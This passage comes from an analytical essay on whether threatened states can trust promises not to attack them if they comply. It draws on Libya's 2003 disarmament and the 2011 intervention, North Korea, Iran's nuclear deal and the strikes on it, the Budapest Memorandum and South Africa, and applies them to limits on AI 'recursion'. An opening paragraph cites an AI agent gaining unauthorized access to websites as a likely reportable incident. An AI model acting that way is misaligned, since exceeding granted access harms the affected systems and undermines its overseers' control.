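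Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn a rival about incidents they have not disclosed. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

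For a promise to spare compliant programs, the channel would be most useful when an incident was an accident. If a government reports that one of its companies' agents has entered a rival's data center, the report is easier to believe because it embarrasses the government, particularly if it arrives before the victim has noticed. A denial is much less convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. A denial could reassure anyone only if the channel also carried logs or led to a joint inquiry.

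The channel might also fail to cover the incidents that matter most to a compliant state. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson listed deliberate attacks using AI and accidents during AI research as possible incidents. A training run that failed for unknown reasons inside a single laboratory might fit neither description, unless the governments agreed that suspicion of sabotage alone was enough to open an inquiry.

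## Libya's disarmament in 2003 and the intervention of 2011

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs after Britain and the United States had repeatedly assured its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, that they were not trying to remove him. In March 2011, both countries began bombing his forces, and by the end of October he had lost power and was dead. Whether they broke a promise depends on what they had told him and which of his actions the promise covered.

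### Sanctions and the Lockerbie bombing

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began seeking nuclear weapons the next year, at first for prestige and to offset Israel's arsenal. Libyan envoys tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India, and all three refused. Libya ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, under Soviet pressure, but kept working on weapons in secret.

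Disputes over terrorism, oil and territorial waters turned the United States against Gaddafi. In January 1986, the Reagan administration imposed comprehensive sanctions. That April, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a nightclub in West Berlin, American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of Gaddafi's homes. Pauly argues that the air strikes made American threats believable but also convinced Gaddafi that Washington wanted him gone. He continued the nuclear program and now wanted a bomb partly to deter another American attack.

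On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States held Libya responsible and in 1991 indicted two of its intelligence agents. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them the next year. A senior Libyan official told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear program before the UN sanctions began, but that the offer had been received coolly.

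Pauly does not count Libya's defiance in these years as evidence for the assurance dilemma. The United States wanted to end Gaddafi's rule, so it could not sincerely promise to spare him without first changing that aim.

*Who "Won" Libya?*, an article by the political scientists Jentleson and Whytock from the winter of 2005–06, describes how international support for the UN sanctions was fading by 1997. In August 1998, Britain and the United States proposed trying the two Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. The UN would suspend its sanctions when the suspects arrived, while American sanctions would stay in place until Libya dealt with its weapons programs. Libya could now get relief from the UN sanctions by conceding only on the bombing.

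Gaddafi suspected that the trial might become a way to remove him. In February 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to assure him that Britain and the United States would not use it "to undermine the Libyan regime." South African President Nelson Mandela also vouched for them. The suspects arrived in the Netherlands on April 5, 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. A Scottish court convicted one of them in January 2001 and acquitted the other. In August 2003, Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion.

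### The secret talks

In May 1999, American, British and Libyan officials began meeting in secret. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it and partly because intelligence reports showed no urgent danger from Libyan weapons. They suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

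After the September 11 attacks, American threats became much more alarming. Libya's foreign minister recalled that President Bush sent word through Algeria's president that Libya must get rid of its banned weapons or he would destroy them "and destroy everything with no discussion." Gaddafi offered to share intelligence on terrorists, but around the end of 2001 Libya paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who ran a black market in nuclear technology, between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. William Burns, the American diplomat who had resumed the talks, found the Libyans nervous about hidden agendas and told them the United States had no interest in regime change.

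Pauly reads the payment as evidence that a stronger threat made Gaddafi hold more tightly to his insurance. The timing weakens this reading somewhat, because by Jentleson and Whytock's account Libya had ordered the 10,000 centrifuges in 2000 and the first parts arrived that December. The payment may have continued a purchase begun before the new threat, although it still shows that the threat did not stop him.

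In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam approached MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, about resolving the dispute over Libya's weapons. Three meetings between April and August made little progress. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, and the British and Americans answered that Libya would have to disarm first. Gaddafi feared that admitting to the weapons would give Washington a case for war. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister, adding that the Americans had implicated Saddam Hussein and now wanted to implicate Gaddafi too.

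The deadlock began to break in October 2003, when American and British agents intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and took it to the Italian port of Taranto. The ship carried five containers of centrifuge equipment listed as used machine parts. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, knew about the seizure but not about the talks, and planned to announce it at a press conference. The White House stopped him because Bush and Blair had decided to tell Libya privately.

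On October 7, Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 flew to Libya and confronted its intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Seif al-Islam later said their discretion persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext to attack. American and British experts entered the country within two weeks, but the Libyans still claimed their nuclear work was only for electricity. On November 20, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing the program with the Libyan official in charge of it. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead.

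Then American troops captured Saddam, and the television pictures nearly undid the agreement. Gaddafi suggested a delay and asked again whether the United States would come after him. Blair reassured him in a half-hour phone call. On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its banned weapons.

### What Libya gave up and who checked

Libya promised to end its nuclear weapons program, destroy its chemical weapons and scrap missiles that could carry 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers. Hart and Kile note in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libya also agreed to let international inspectors verify its compliance.

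By March 2004, Libya had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified the nuclear test ban treaty and signed an agreement giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider inspection rights. By September, all the equipment and material from Khan's network had left the country. The Security Council welcomed Libya's decision to disarm in April 2004, according to UN News' *UN Security Council commends Libya for decision to abandon WMD programmes* (2004).

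The first American and British inspections found more nuclear activity than expected and large amounts of chemical agent, but no evidence of an offensive biological program. Some chemical weapons remained in Libya for years, and in 2006 the United States was still considering whether to help pay for destroying them.

Libya therefore gave up much more than a state would under a limit on intelligence recursion. Little of Libya's program was left to protect, so Gaddafi's reward had to come from elsewhere, mainly the end of sanctions and the survival of his government.

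### What Britain and the United States promised

Libya received at least seven assurances over seven years, from different people and in different forms.

| Date | Source | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | Kofi Annan, with British and American agreement | Letter to Gaddafi | The Lockerbie trial would not be used against his government |
| Autumn 2001 | William Burns | Spoken, in secret talks | The United States had no interest in regime change |
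| Autumn 2002 | Tony Blair | Private letter | A weapons deal would bring normal relations |
| November 2003 | George W. Bush | Private message, delivered by Kappes | He personally wanted friendship |
| December 2003 | Tony Blair | Telephone call | Britain and the United States would "respond positively" to a full admission |
| December 19, 2003 | Bush and Blair | Public statements | Libya could expect better relations |
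| June 26, 2006 | Britain | Signed and published joint letter | Neither country would use or threaten force against the other |

None of the assurances to Libya set a time limit, and the United States made its most explicit statement about regime change in private. Jentleson and Whytock call the repeated reassurances on this "absolutely crucial" to the agreement. They also report that in the last days of the negotiations Gaddafi insisted that the United States drop the goal of regime change if he gave up the weapons, and that British officials brokered the final terms. The public statements were vaguer. According to the Acronym Institute's text, Blair said that Libya's actions entitled it to rejoin the international community. Bush spoke of an open path to better relations for leaders who gave up such weapons.

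American officials later played down what they had offered. One wrote in eJournal USA, a State Department publication, that the two governments "did not offer specific promises or rewards" and had said only that they would reciprocate Libya's good faith. The two accounts can both be true, since Burns could tell the Libyans what Washington wanted without guaranteeing that its aims would stay the same. But a government deciding whether to disarm would still take such a statement as a promise, since otherwise it would have no reason to ask for it.

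Only Britain put a general commitment in writing. Britain's UN ambassador sent the full text of the agreement to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006* (Jones Parry, 2006). Each country agreed to refrain from threatening or using force against the other's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way incompatible with the purposes of the UN. Each also recalled its duty not to organize or encourage civil strife in the other. Britain agreed to ask the Security Council to act if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defenses. The text has no expiry date and includes the hope that Libya's decision would be an example to other states.

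The United States declined to sign anything similar. Nguyen reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* that an American official said in August 2006 that such an arrangement would be premature. Libya's written promise therefore came from the weaker of the two governments that had threatened it.

Washington delivered much of what it had led Libya to expect, though slowly. It began easing sanctions in April 2004 and lifted most of the rest that September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and then removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libyan leaders still complained before 2011 that the rewards for disarming were small.

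### Why Gaddafi agreed

Bush and Vice President Cheney credited Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq. Cheney liked to point out that Libya made its announcement five days after the capture of Saddam. But the secret talks show that Libya had already revealed its most sensitive work by then, and that the capture made Gaddafi hesitate. The invasion may have mattered more than the capture. Libya approached MI6 as American troops were gathering near Iraq, and Jentleson and Whytock accept that the use of force there influenced Gaddafi. But they doubt it was the most important reason, since he could also have concluded that a war in Iraq left the United States less able to attack Libya.

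Pauly attributes the breakthrough to three steps that made the promise more believable. The first was to separate the demands, tying UN sanctions to Lockerbie and American sanctions to weapons. Libya could then test its opponents' good faith on one dispute before taking a risk on the other. The separation also let Washington drop regime change as an aim while keeping it as a threat, a distinction Libya took several years to believe.

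Britain and the United States also kept the talks secret from people who might have wrecked them. Bush had the CIA handle the negotiations and did not tell Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or Secretary of State Colin Powell. Bolton learned of the agreement only when it was done or nearly done. Israel, which could have bombed Libyan sites, knew nothing about the talks either. Before the first meeting, in Geneva, former Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak walked into the hotel breakfast room where Kappes was waiting for the Libyans, and a British officer hurried out to send the Libyans to another floor.

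Finally, the two governments showed Libya what they already knew, and each disclosure of intelligence brought a further admission. Like Iraq after the Gulf War, Libya admitted very little until it learned that its opponents already had the evidence. The interception of the *BBC China* strengthened the threat, raising p in the compliance inequality, because it showed that Libya could not hide. It also made the promise more believable, lowering q, because Britain and the United States kept the evidence private when they could have used it to justify a war.

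This explanation fits the order of events well, but much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the story. Few American documents are public, and nobody knows what became of Libya's records after 2011. Pauly relies on the memoirs and interviews of officials such as William Tobey, who worked on the agreement for Bush, and on what Seif al-Islam told journalists while Libya was courting the West. He concedes that he has little direct evidence that Libya noticed the effort to exclude opponents of the deal. The best sign that it did is that the Libyans asked to meet someone senior enough to speak for the whole British government.

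Jentleson and Whytock give more weight to conditions inside Libya. Sanctions had kept American equipment out of an oil industry that depended on it, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts. Islamist groups were attacking the government, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with the officials who wanted foreign investment. This account is compatible with Pauly's, because a ruler who wanted to trade away his weapons would still need to believe that the other side would keep its word. But it suggests that the same three steps might have failed with a government that was under less pressure or valued its program more.

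### The war of 2011

Protests against Gaddafi began in February 2011 and soon became an armed rebellion. According to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), a defense of the intervention, the violence had killed at least 1,000 people by the time foreign forces intervened. On February 26, the Security Council unanimously declared that attacks on Libyan civilians might amount to crimes against humanity. As Gaddafi's army advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, the Arab League endorsed a no-fly zone.

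On March 17, the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorized member states to enforce a no-fly zone and take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. American-led strikes began two days later. NATO then ran a seven-month campaign (Wedgwood and Dorn, *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011*, 2015). The participating governments formed an international contact group, which supported the rebels and pressed Gaddafi to step down. Rebels captured him near Sirte on October 20, and he died that day.

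Pauly looked for signs that American officials had weighed the 2003 bargain before they decided to attack, and found almost none. Several members of President Obama's government described the debate in memoirs, and *The New York Times* interviewed more than half a dozen participants. They recalled arguments about a possible massacre, support for democracy in the Middle East and the risks of another war. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Vice President Joe Biden opposed the intervention, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton supported it, but none of the senior officials appears to have mentioned the weapons agreement. Obama wrote that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

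This is a problem for any promise that relies on the promiser's reputation. In the earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile, R is what a government loses by breaking a promise, and it restrains the government only if its leaders think about it. Obama's advisers met to discuss a humanitarian emergency and acted as though R were close to zero. The secrecy of the 2003 talks may have contributed by leaving few officials who felt responsible for the bargain, but Burns, who had negotiated with the Libyans, was still in government in 2011.

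### Whether Britain and the United States broke a promise

Pauly thinks that the United States and Britain both broke their word to Gaddafi. At every stage of the negotiations he had asked whether they meant to overthrow him, and they had told him that they did not. Eight years later they helped to overthrow him. Burns acknowledges in his memoir that Gaddafi had kept his side of the deal on weapons and terrorism. Cebul and colleagues write more cautiously that the United States "arguably" reneged.

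Defenders of the intervention argue that it broke no promise to Gaddafi. Britain and the United States were negotiating over Lockerbie and weapons, and they kept their word on both. There is no record of an American assurance that Washington would stand aside whatever Gaddafi did to Libyans. In the defenders' view, he created a new situation that the bargain had never covered when he sent his army against a rebellious city, and the Security Council authorized the response.

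Part of this defense depends on a disputed fact. Alan Kuperman argues in *Lessons from Libya*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that the uprising was violent from the start, that Gaddafi did not target civilians, and that NATO mainly wanted to overthrow him. He estimates that the intervention made the war about six times as long. If he is right, the emergency that justified setting the assurance aside was much smaller than Western governments believed. They could still have acted sincerely, since officials had to judge in advance what might happen in Benghazi.

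The British letter is the hardest text for the defense to explain, but it isn't conclusive. Its ban on force follows the wording of the UN Charter, which allows force authorized by the Security Council, so air strikes to protect civilians under Resolution 1973 can be reconciled with it. Helping one side win a civil war is harder to reconcile with the letter, which commits both countries to non-interference and cites their duty not to encourage civil strife. Britain can reply that the letter also mentions universal respect for human rights, but nothing in it makes the ban on interference conditional on that.

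Other governments drew a similar line between protecting civilians and removing Gaddafi. GPPi's *Lessons in Statecraft Still to Be Learned* (2016) says that India, Brazil and South Africa felt betrayed by how NATO leaders used the mandate, which made them more willing to support Russia and China in blocking action on Syria. Their grievance concerned the resolution and had little to do with the weapons agreement.

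The United States did not clearly break any published commitment, and Britain probably broke part of one. But both went back on what Gaddafi had most wanted to hear, that his government would survive if he disarmed. A threatened state will care more about that than about the wording of the commitments, because its leaders have to predict whether they will be attacked, however lawyers later classify the attack.

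Many people have concluded that disarmament led to Gaddafi's death. That is true only if Libya would otherwise have had a usable bomb by 2011 and the bomb would have kept NATO away. The first condition is doubtful. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Libya's project was "better described as a plan than a program," because the country lacked the experts to run it, and many of the centrifuges it bought were outdated. At the time, American intelligence thought Libya could build a warhead by 2007, which analysts later judged an overestimate. Pauly replies that Gaddafi thought he was only a few years away, that Libya had warhead designs and was still spending heavily, and that nobody can now know whether it would have succeeded.

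Keeping the weapons program was not safe either. The United States had threatened to destroy it and had already infiltrated its main supplier. If Libya had refused to disarm, it might have faced air strikes in 2004 or 2005, along with sanctions that would have left it poorer when the uprising came. Gaddafi went more than seven years without being attacked, and a ruler who expected an earlier attack could reasonably have made the same choice. If Gaddafi made a mistake, it was thinking that the agreement also protected him in disputes that weren't about weapons.

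### A promise about one issue

Separating the demands helped make the 2003 agreement possible, but it limited the protection the agreement gave Gaddafi. A state that promises only not to attack over weapons remains free to attack for any other reason. A promise never to attack would have protected him more, but Britain and the United States could hardly have told him that they would ignore a massacre, and he would have had little reason to believe them.

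In the earlier example of a war over Taiwan, the risk of an attack over another issue was the same whether or not the threatened state complied. Libya's experience suggests that complying can raise that risk, because a state that gives up a potential deterrent may be easier to attack in every later dispute.

Suppose, as before, that B = 40, L = 60 and V = 100, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.1 for the AI dispute alone. Suppose also that crossing the threshold would make the state strong enough to keep the chance of an attack over some other quarrel at 10 percent. The state then does better to comply only if that chance would be below 40 percent under compliance. If it would be 50 percent, the state crosses, even if the promise about AI is perfectly reliable (q = 0).

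How much compliance raises this risk depends on what else protects the state. China and the United States would still have their nuclear weapons if they stopped short of recursion, so a limit on AI would probably add little to the danger of attack over Taiwan or anything else. A state with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally is closer to Libya's position. It might see advanced AI as its only way to deter a stronger power, and a promise that covered only AI would not protect it in any other dispute with that power.

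The threatening state's domestic politics matter too. Libya's agreement had supporters in Washington while Bush wanted to show other governments that disarming brought benefits. By 2011, the officials who decided on war were thinking about Benghazi, and no procedure required them to consider what Libya had been told. A government that promised to spare a compliant AI program could break its promise in the same way during a crisis over human rights, trade or an ally's security. Its leaders might approve an attack on a rival's power grid without asking whether it would also shut down the data centers they had promised to leave alone.

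## What North Korea, Iran and Ukraine add to the Libyan record

Since 2011, governments under pressure to give up nuclear weapons have often pointed to Gaddafi's fate. This is weak evidence that Libya influenced them, because a government that never meant to disarm could use the same excuse. It would be better evidence if a state had refused a deal after 2011 that it would have accepted before. North Korea has cited Libya more than any other government, but its policy was much the same before the 2011 war. Iran had as much reason for alarm, yet it accepted limits on its nuclear program less than four years after Gaddafi died.

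### North Korea before and after the war in Libya

On March 22, 2011, three days after the air strikes on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament "was used as an invasion tactic to disarm the country," in a translation PRI (2011) took from a South Korean newspaper. The ministry suggested that the West had duped Libya with promises of aid and better relations, according to a press report that National Review (2011) reprinted.

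In January 2005, the American congressman Tom Lantos, who had visited Gaddafi several times, went to Pyongyang to recommend that North Korea follow Libya's example. He spent much of his time there with Kim Kye Gwan, the vice foreign minister and main nuclear negotiator, according to *A “Libyan Model” for North Korean Denuclearization?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. North Korea rejected the idea and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, while Gaddafi's relations with Washington were still improving. It tested another in 2009.

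Libya therefore cannot explain why North Korea built the bomb, or why it refused to copy Libya when the bargain still looked good. The war might have ruined a later deal. Scott Snyder of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in 2011 that a deal based on a 2005 joint statement had still been possible. But according to a news report reposted by the website No Base Stories Korea (2011), talks had already been stalled for more than two years because of UN sanctions over North Korea's weapons tests and, most recently, the sinking of a South Korean warship and the shelling of an island.

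A better test came in 2018, after President Trump and Kim Jong Un agreed to meet. John Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, told CBS that "we're looking at the Libya model of 2003, 2004," Business Insider reported. Bolton took that model to mean disarming first. When an interviewer asked whether North Korea would have to surrender all its weapons before receiving any concessions, he gave much the same answer, according to Asia Times.

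Kim Kye Gwan, who had listened to Lantos thirteen years earlier, replied on May 16. He accused the United States of trying "to impose on our dignified state the destiny of Libya or Iraq," and threatened to end the dialogue if Washington insisted on "unilateral nuclear abandonment," according to the Arms Control Association's *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*. He also called the comparison absurd because North Korea had nuclear weapons and Libya had only begun to work on them.

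Trump said the next day that he was not following the Libyan model. Bolton had used Libya as an example of the bargain on offer, but Trump seemed to have the war of 2011 in mind, and suggested that something similar would probably happen if there were no deal.

After the quarrel, Trump canceled the summit on May 24, but he changed his mind and met Kim in Singapore on June 12. In their joint statement, Trump committed the United States to "security guarantees" and Kim reaffirmed his commitment to complete denuclearization. The next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, failed because the two leaders could not agree on how many sanctions the United States should lift in return for closing North Korea's main nuclear complex. Libya's fate had made it harder for Washington to ask North Korea to disarm first. Any larger effect is hard to see, since North Korea might have refused to give up a working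 arsenal anyway.

North Korean leaders have kept using the argument and added new examples. After a nuclear test in February 2013, the state news agency spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programs halfway, according to Transcend Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. In March 2026, weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Kim Jong Un told his parliament that events had vindicated his decision to "reject the enemies' sweet talk." The New York Times' *Kim Jong un cites US Iran war* notes that he did not name Iran. Kim may believe this, but he also needs to justify the economic cost of the weapons to his own people, and each American attack helps him do so.

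### Why Iran accepted a deal in 2015

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, complained that the United States had a habit of "backpedaling on its commitments." His government still agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on July 14, 2015. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power reactors but far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It also promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to accept much wider inspections. In return, the other governments agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear program.

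Unlike Libya, Iran kept a working program. In the compliance inequality, B was well above zero, so Iran had something to lose by cheating.

Pauly explains the agreement with the same three steps he finds in the Libyan case. The United States separated the nuclear sanctions from those over terrorism and human rights, so Iran could settle one dispute at a time. It also did not force Iran to confess. Inspectors concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, but Iran admitted almost nothing, and the deal still went ahead. American officials already knew most of what a confession would have revealed.

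The United States also had to restrain Israel, which was not party to the talks but could have wrecked them. Israeli leaders came closest to bombing Iran's nuclear sites between 2010 and 2012. The Obama administration refused them the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs they needed, and shared American war plans with them to show that it could carry out a strike itself. It also sent so many senior officials to Israel that, as Obama's adviser Gary Samore recalled, the Israelis would have been embarrassed to attack while a visitor was there. Serious bargaining began only after Israel's debate about a strike had faded. Pauly thinks this timing counts against the view that threats alone moved Iran.

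The timing alone does not show why Iran agreed. Sanctions were doing more damage by then, and Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister, thought that by 2012 American forces could set the Iranian program back by years. The more moderate Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013, although secret talks through Oman had begun the year before. Pauly accepts that these changes helped, but thinks Iran would not have agreed without some confidence that sanctions would end.

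In 2003, after American forces invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its weapons work although nobody had made it a believable promise. Pauly concedes that fear explains this better than his theory does. But Iran also divided the work into open research and hidden projects that it could deny. A frightened government may comply just enough to look safe while keeping the means to start again.

### The American withdrawal and the return of pressure

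IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. The Trump administration certified Iranian compliance twice in 2017. On May 8, 2018, Trump withdrew anyway and brought the sanctions back. His administration then made twelve demands covering missiles and regional conflicts as well as nuclear work, disputes that Obama had kept separate.

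Defenders of the withdrawal had evidence that Iran had lied about its past. In January 2018, Israeli agents stole tens of thousands of pages about its former nuclear weapons program from a Tehran warehouse. Iran had always denied that the program existed. Pauly compared the published files with what inspectors and American intelligence had reported before 2015, and found much new detail but few surprises. The files did not show that Iran was breaking the limits set by the 2015 deal.

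What followed is some of the best evidence that a believable promise matters. When Iran made its concessions between 2013 and 2015, sanctions had cut its oil exports to just over 1 million barrels a day. After 2018 its exports fell further, to less than half a million in 2020, but Iran could no longer rely on the promise and did not give in. It waited about a year and then broke the limits in stages, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent.

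The two periods differ in other ways too. The twelve demands were much harder to accept than a cap on enrichment, and Iran could hope that American voters would replace Trump in 2020. After Biden won, Iranian negotiators asked him for the guarantee that no American government could give, and the deal was not revived.

### The strikes of June 2025

By 2025, Iran had broken most of the limits it accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. It had also stopped the deal's wider inspections in 2021, though inspectors could still visit its declared sites. American and Iranian negotiators met five times that spring, and a sixth round was due in Oman on June 15. The United States was by then demanding that Iran end all uranium enrichment, though the deal had allowed some. On June 12, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on June 22 American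 aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran had just told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the attacks began. More than a year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

| Period | What Iran complied with | What it did not comply with | What its opponents did |
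|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Nearly all the limits and inspections in the deal | A truthful account of its past weapons work, which the deal did not enforce | The United States withdrew and restored sanctions |
| Mid-2019 to June 2025 | Basic inspections of declared sites | Limits on enrichment and stockpiles, and, from 2021, the wider inspections | Sanctions, then Israeli and American strikes |
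| Since June 2025 | Inspections at the Bushehr power plant | Access to the bombed sites and an account of its enriched uranium | Further American and Israeli strikes from February 2026 |

The first period is the only one in which a government punished Iran for something other than crossing the agreed line. The strikes of 2025 hit a program that had crossed it, so they are better evidence of whether American and Israeli threats are believable than of whether compliance would have protected Iran. But Iran started crossing the line only after the United States had left the deal.

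The attack also came while the two sides were still negotiating, two days before their next round of talks. Trump said afterward that he had given Iran sixty days to make a deal and that Israel struck on the sixty-first, so by his account Iran had missed a deadline. A government in Iran's place would reasonably wonder whether future talks were a way to avoid an attack or a cover for one.

### Inspections under threat

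Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the 2025 war, which violates its agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The IAEA cannot confirm what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it is supposed to check every month. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from such a stockpile if it chose to.

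The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing Khamenei and other leaders. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return. Iran replied that it would deal with the agency only under existing agreements and its own laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The deal soon collapsed in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

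Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since asked what the point of an agreement would be if it is "violated two months later and war resumes." He said fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*. In November 2026, Iran, China and Russia jointly told the IAEA's board that full inspections would require credible assurances against further attacks or threats, according to *Iran, China, Russia Set Conditions for Resuming IAEA Inspections* in Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah.

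Iran also fears that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear program, and Iran complained to the IAEA that others might misuse what inspectors learned. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said the country would judge each request for access separately, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*.

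This fear is reasonable, but it is also a convenient excuse for a government with something to hide. Iran will not open the sites until it feels safe from attack, and its adversaries cannot tell whether it is preparing a bomb until it opens them. In November, inspectors reported vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where they believe the uranium is stored, but without access they could not find out why. A state that bombs another's inspected AI data centers could likewise lose its ability to monitor the program, and then have more reason to bomb again.

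Iran has not announced a decision to build a weapon. In November, Araghchi said, "For now, our doctrine has not changed," according to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. But The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that Trump said that month that the United States did not need a deal, and that Qatar, one of the mediators, was still trying to revive the talks on December 1.

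### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine gave up far more than Libya or Iran. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had physical custody, but Moscow kept the launch codes. On December 5, 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum with it. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

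The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from using force or economic pressure against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. They would seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and would consult if a question arose about any of these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" would imply a military commitment, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means guarantees.

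In 2014, Russia seized and annexed Crimea and backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations, and Russia refused to take part. President Vladimir Putin argued that if a revolution had taken place in Kyiv, it had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. On February 24, 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

Russia broke the memorandum, but the promise it broke was not a coercive assurance, because Russia had not threatened to invade unless Ukraine disarmed. Its pledge was closer to a non-aggression pact. Most of the coercion came from the United States, which had warned that Ukraine would lose aid and face isolation if it kept the weapons. After Ukraine agreed to give them up, the United States built normal relations with it. Britain and the United States also kept their few obligations in 2014, since they had promised only to consult.

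Ukraine's experience supports the same point about later disputes as Libya's. Russia attacked over territory and Ukraine's ties to the West, and Ukraine would have been more dangerous to invade with a working arsenal. But to have one, Ukraine would have had to replace the Russian launch controls and maintain the warheads during an economic collapse, probably under sanctions from both Russia and the United States. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine finished.

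A threatening state could use Putin's excuse to escape an AI agreement, claiming that its promise had lapsed because the threatened state had a new government. The agreement could guard against this by stating that the promise is made to the country, whoever governs it.

### South Africa

South Africa is the usual example of a state that disarmed safely. It dismantled its six bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991, and waited until March 1993 to reveal that the bombs had existed. Nobody attacked it. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day it joined the treaty, but the legal ground was that South Africa had met conditions about ending apartheid.

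The example is weak evidence of whether states keep promises, because South Africa did not disarm in return for one. South Africa also had few enemies left with a reason to attack. Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the country was moving toward majority rule, which its foreign critics had wanted. A threatened AI program would be in a very different position if its rivals still feared it after it complied.

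South Africa also avoided the cheater's dilemma that trapped Iraq. It disclosed its bombs only after destroying them, and inspectors could check its account against surviving records from its enrichment plant. It even kept its highly enriched uranium, under inspection, despite American requests to give it up. Outside estimates in 2015 put the amount at roughly 220 kilograms, about half the weight of the Iranian stockpile that has alarmed governments since 2025. Other governments tolerated South Africa's stockpile because they did not expect it to build another bomb.

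### What a handful of cases can show

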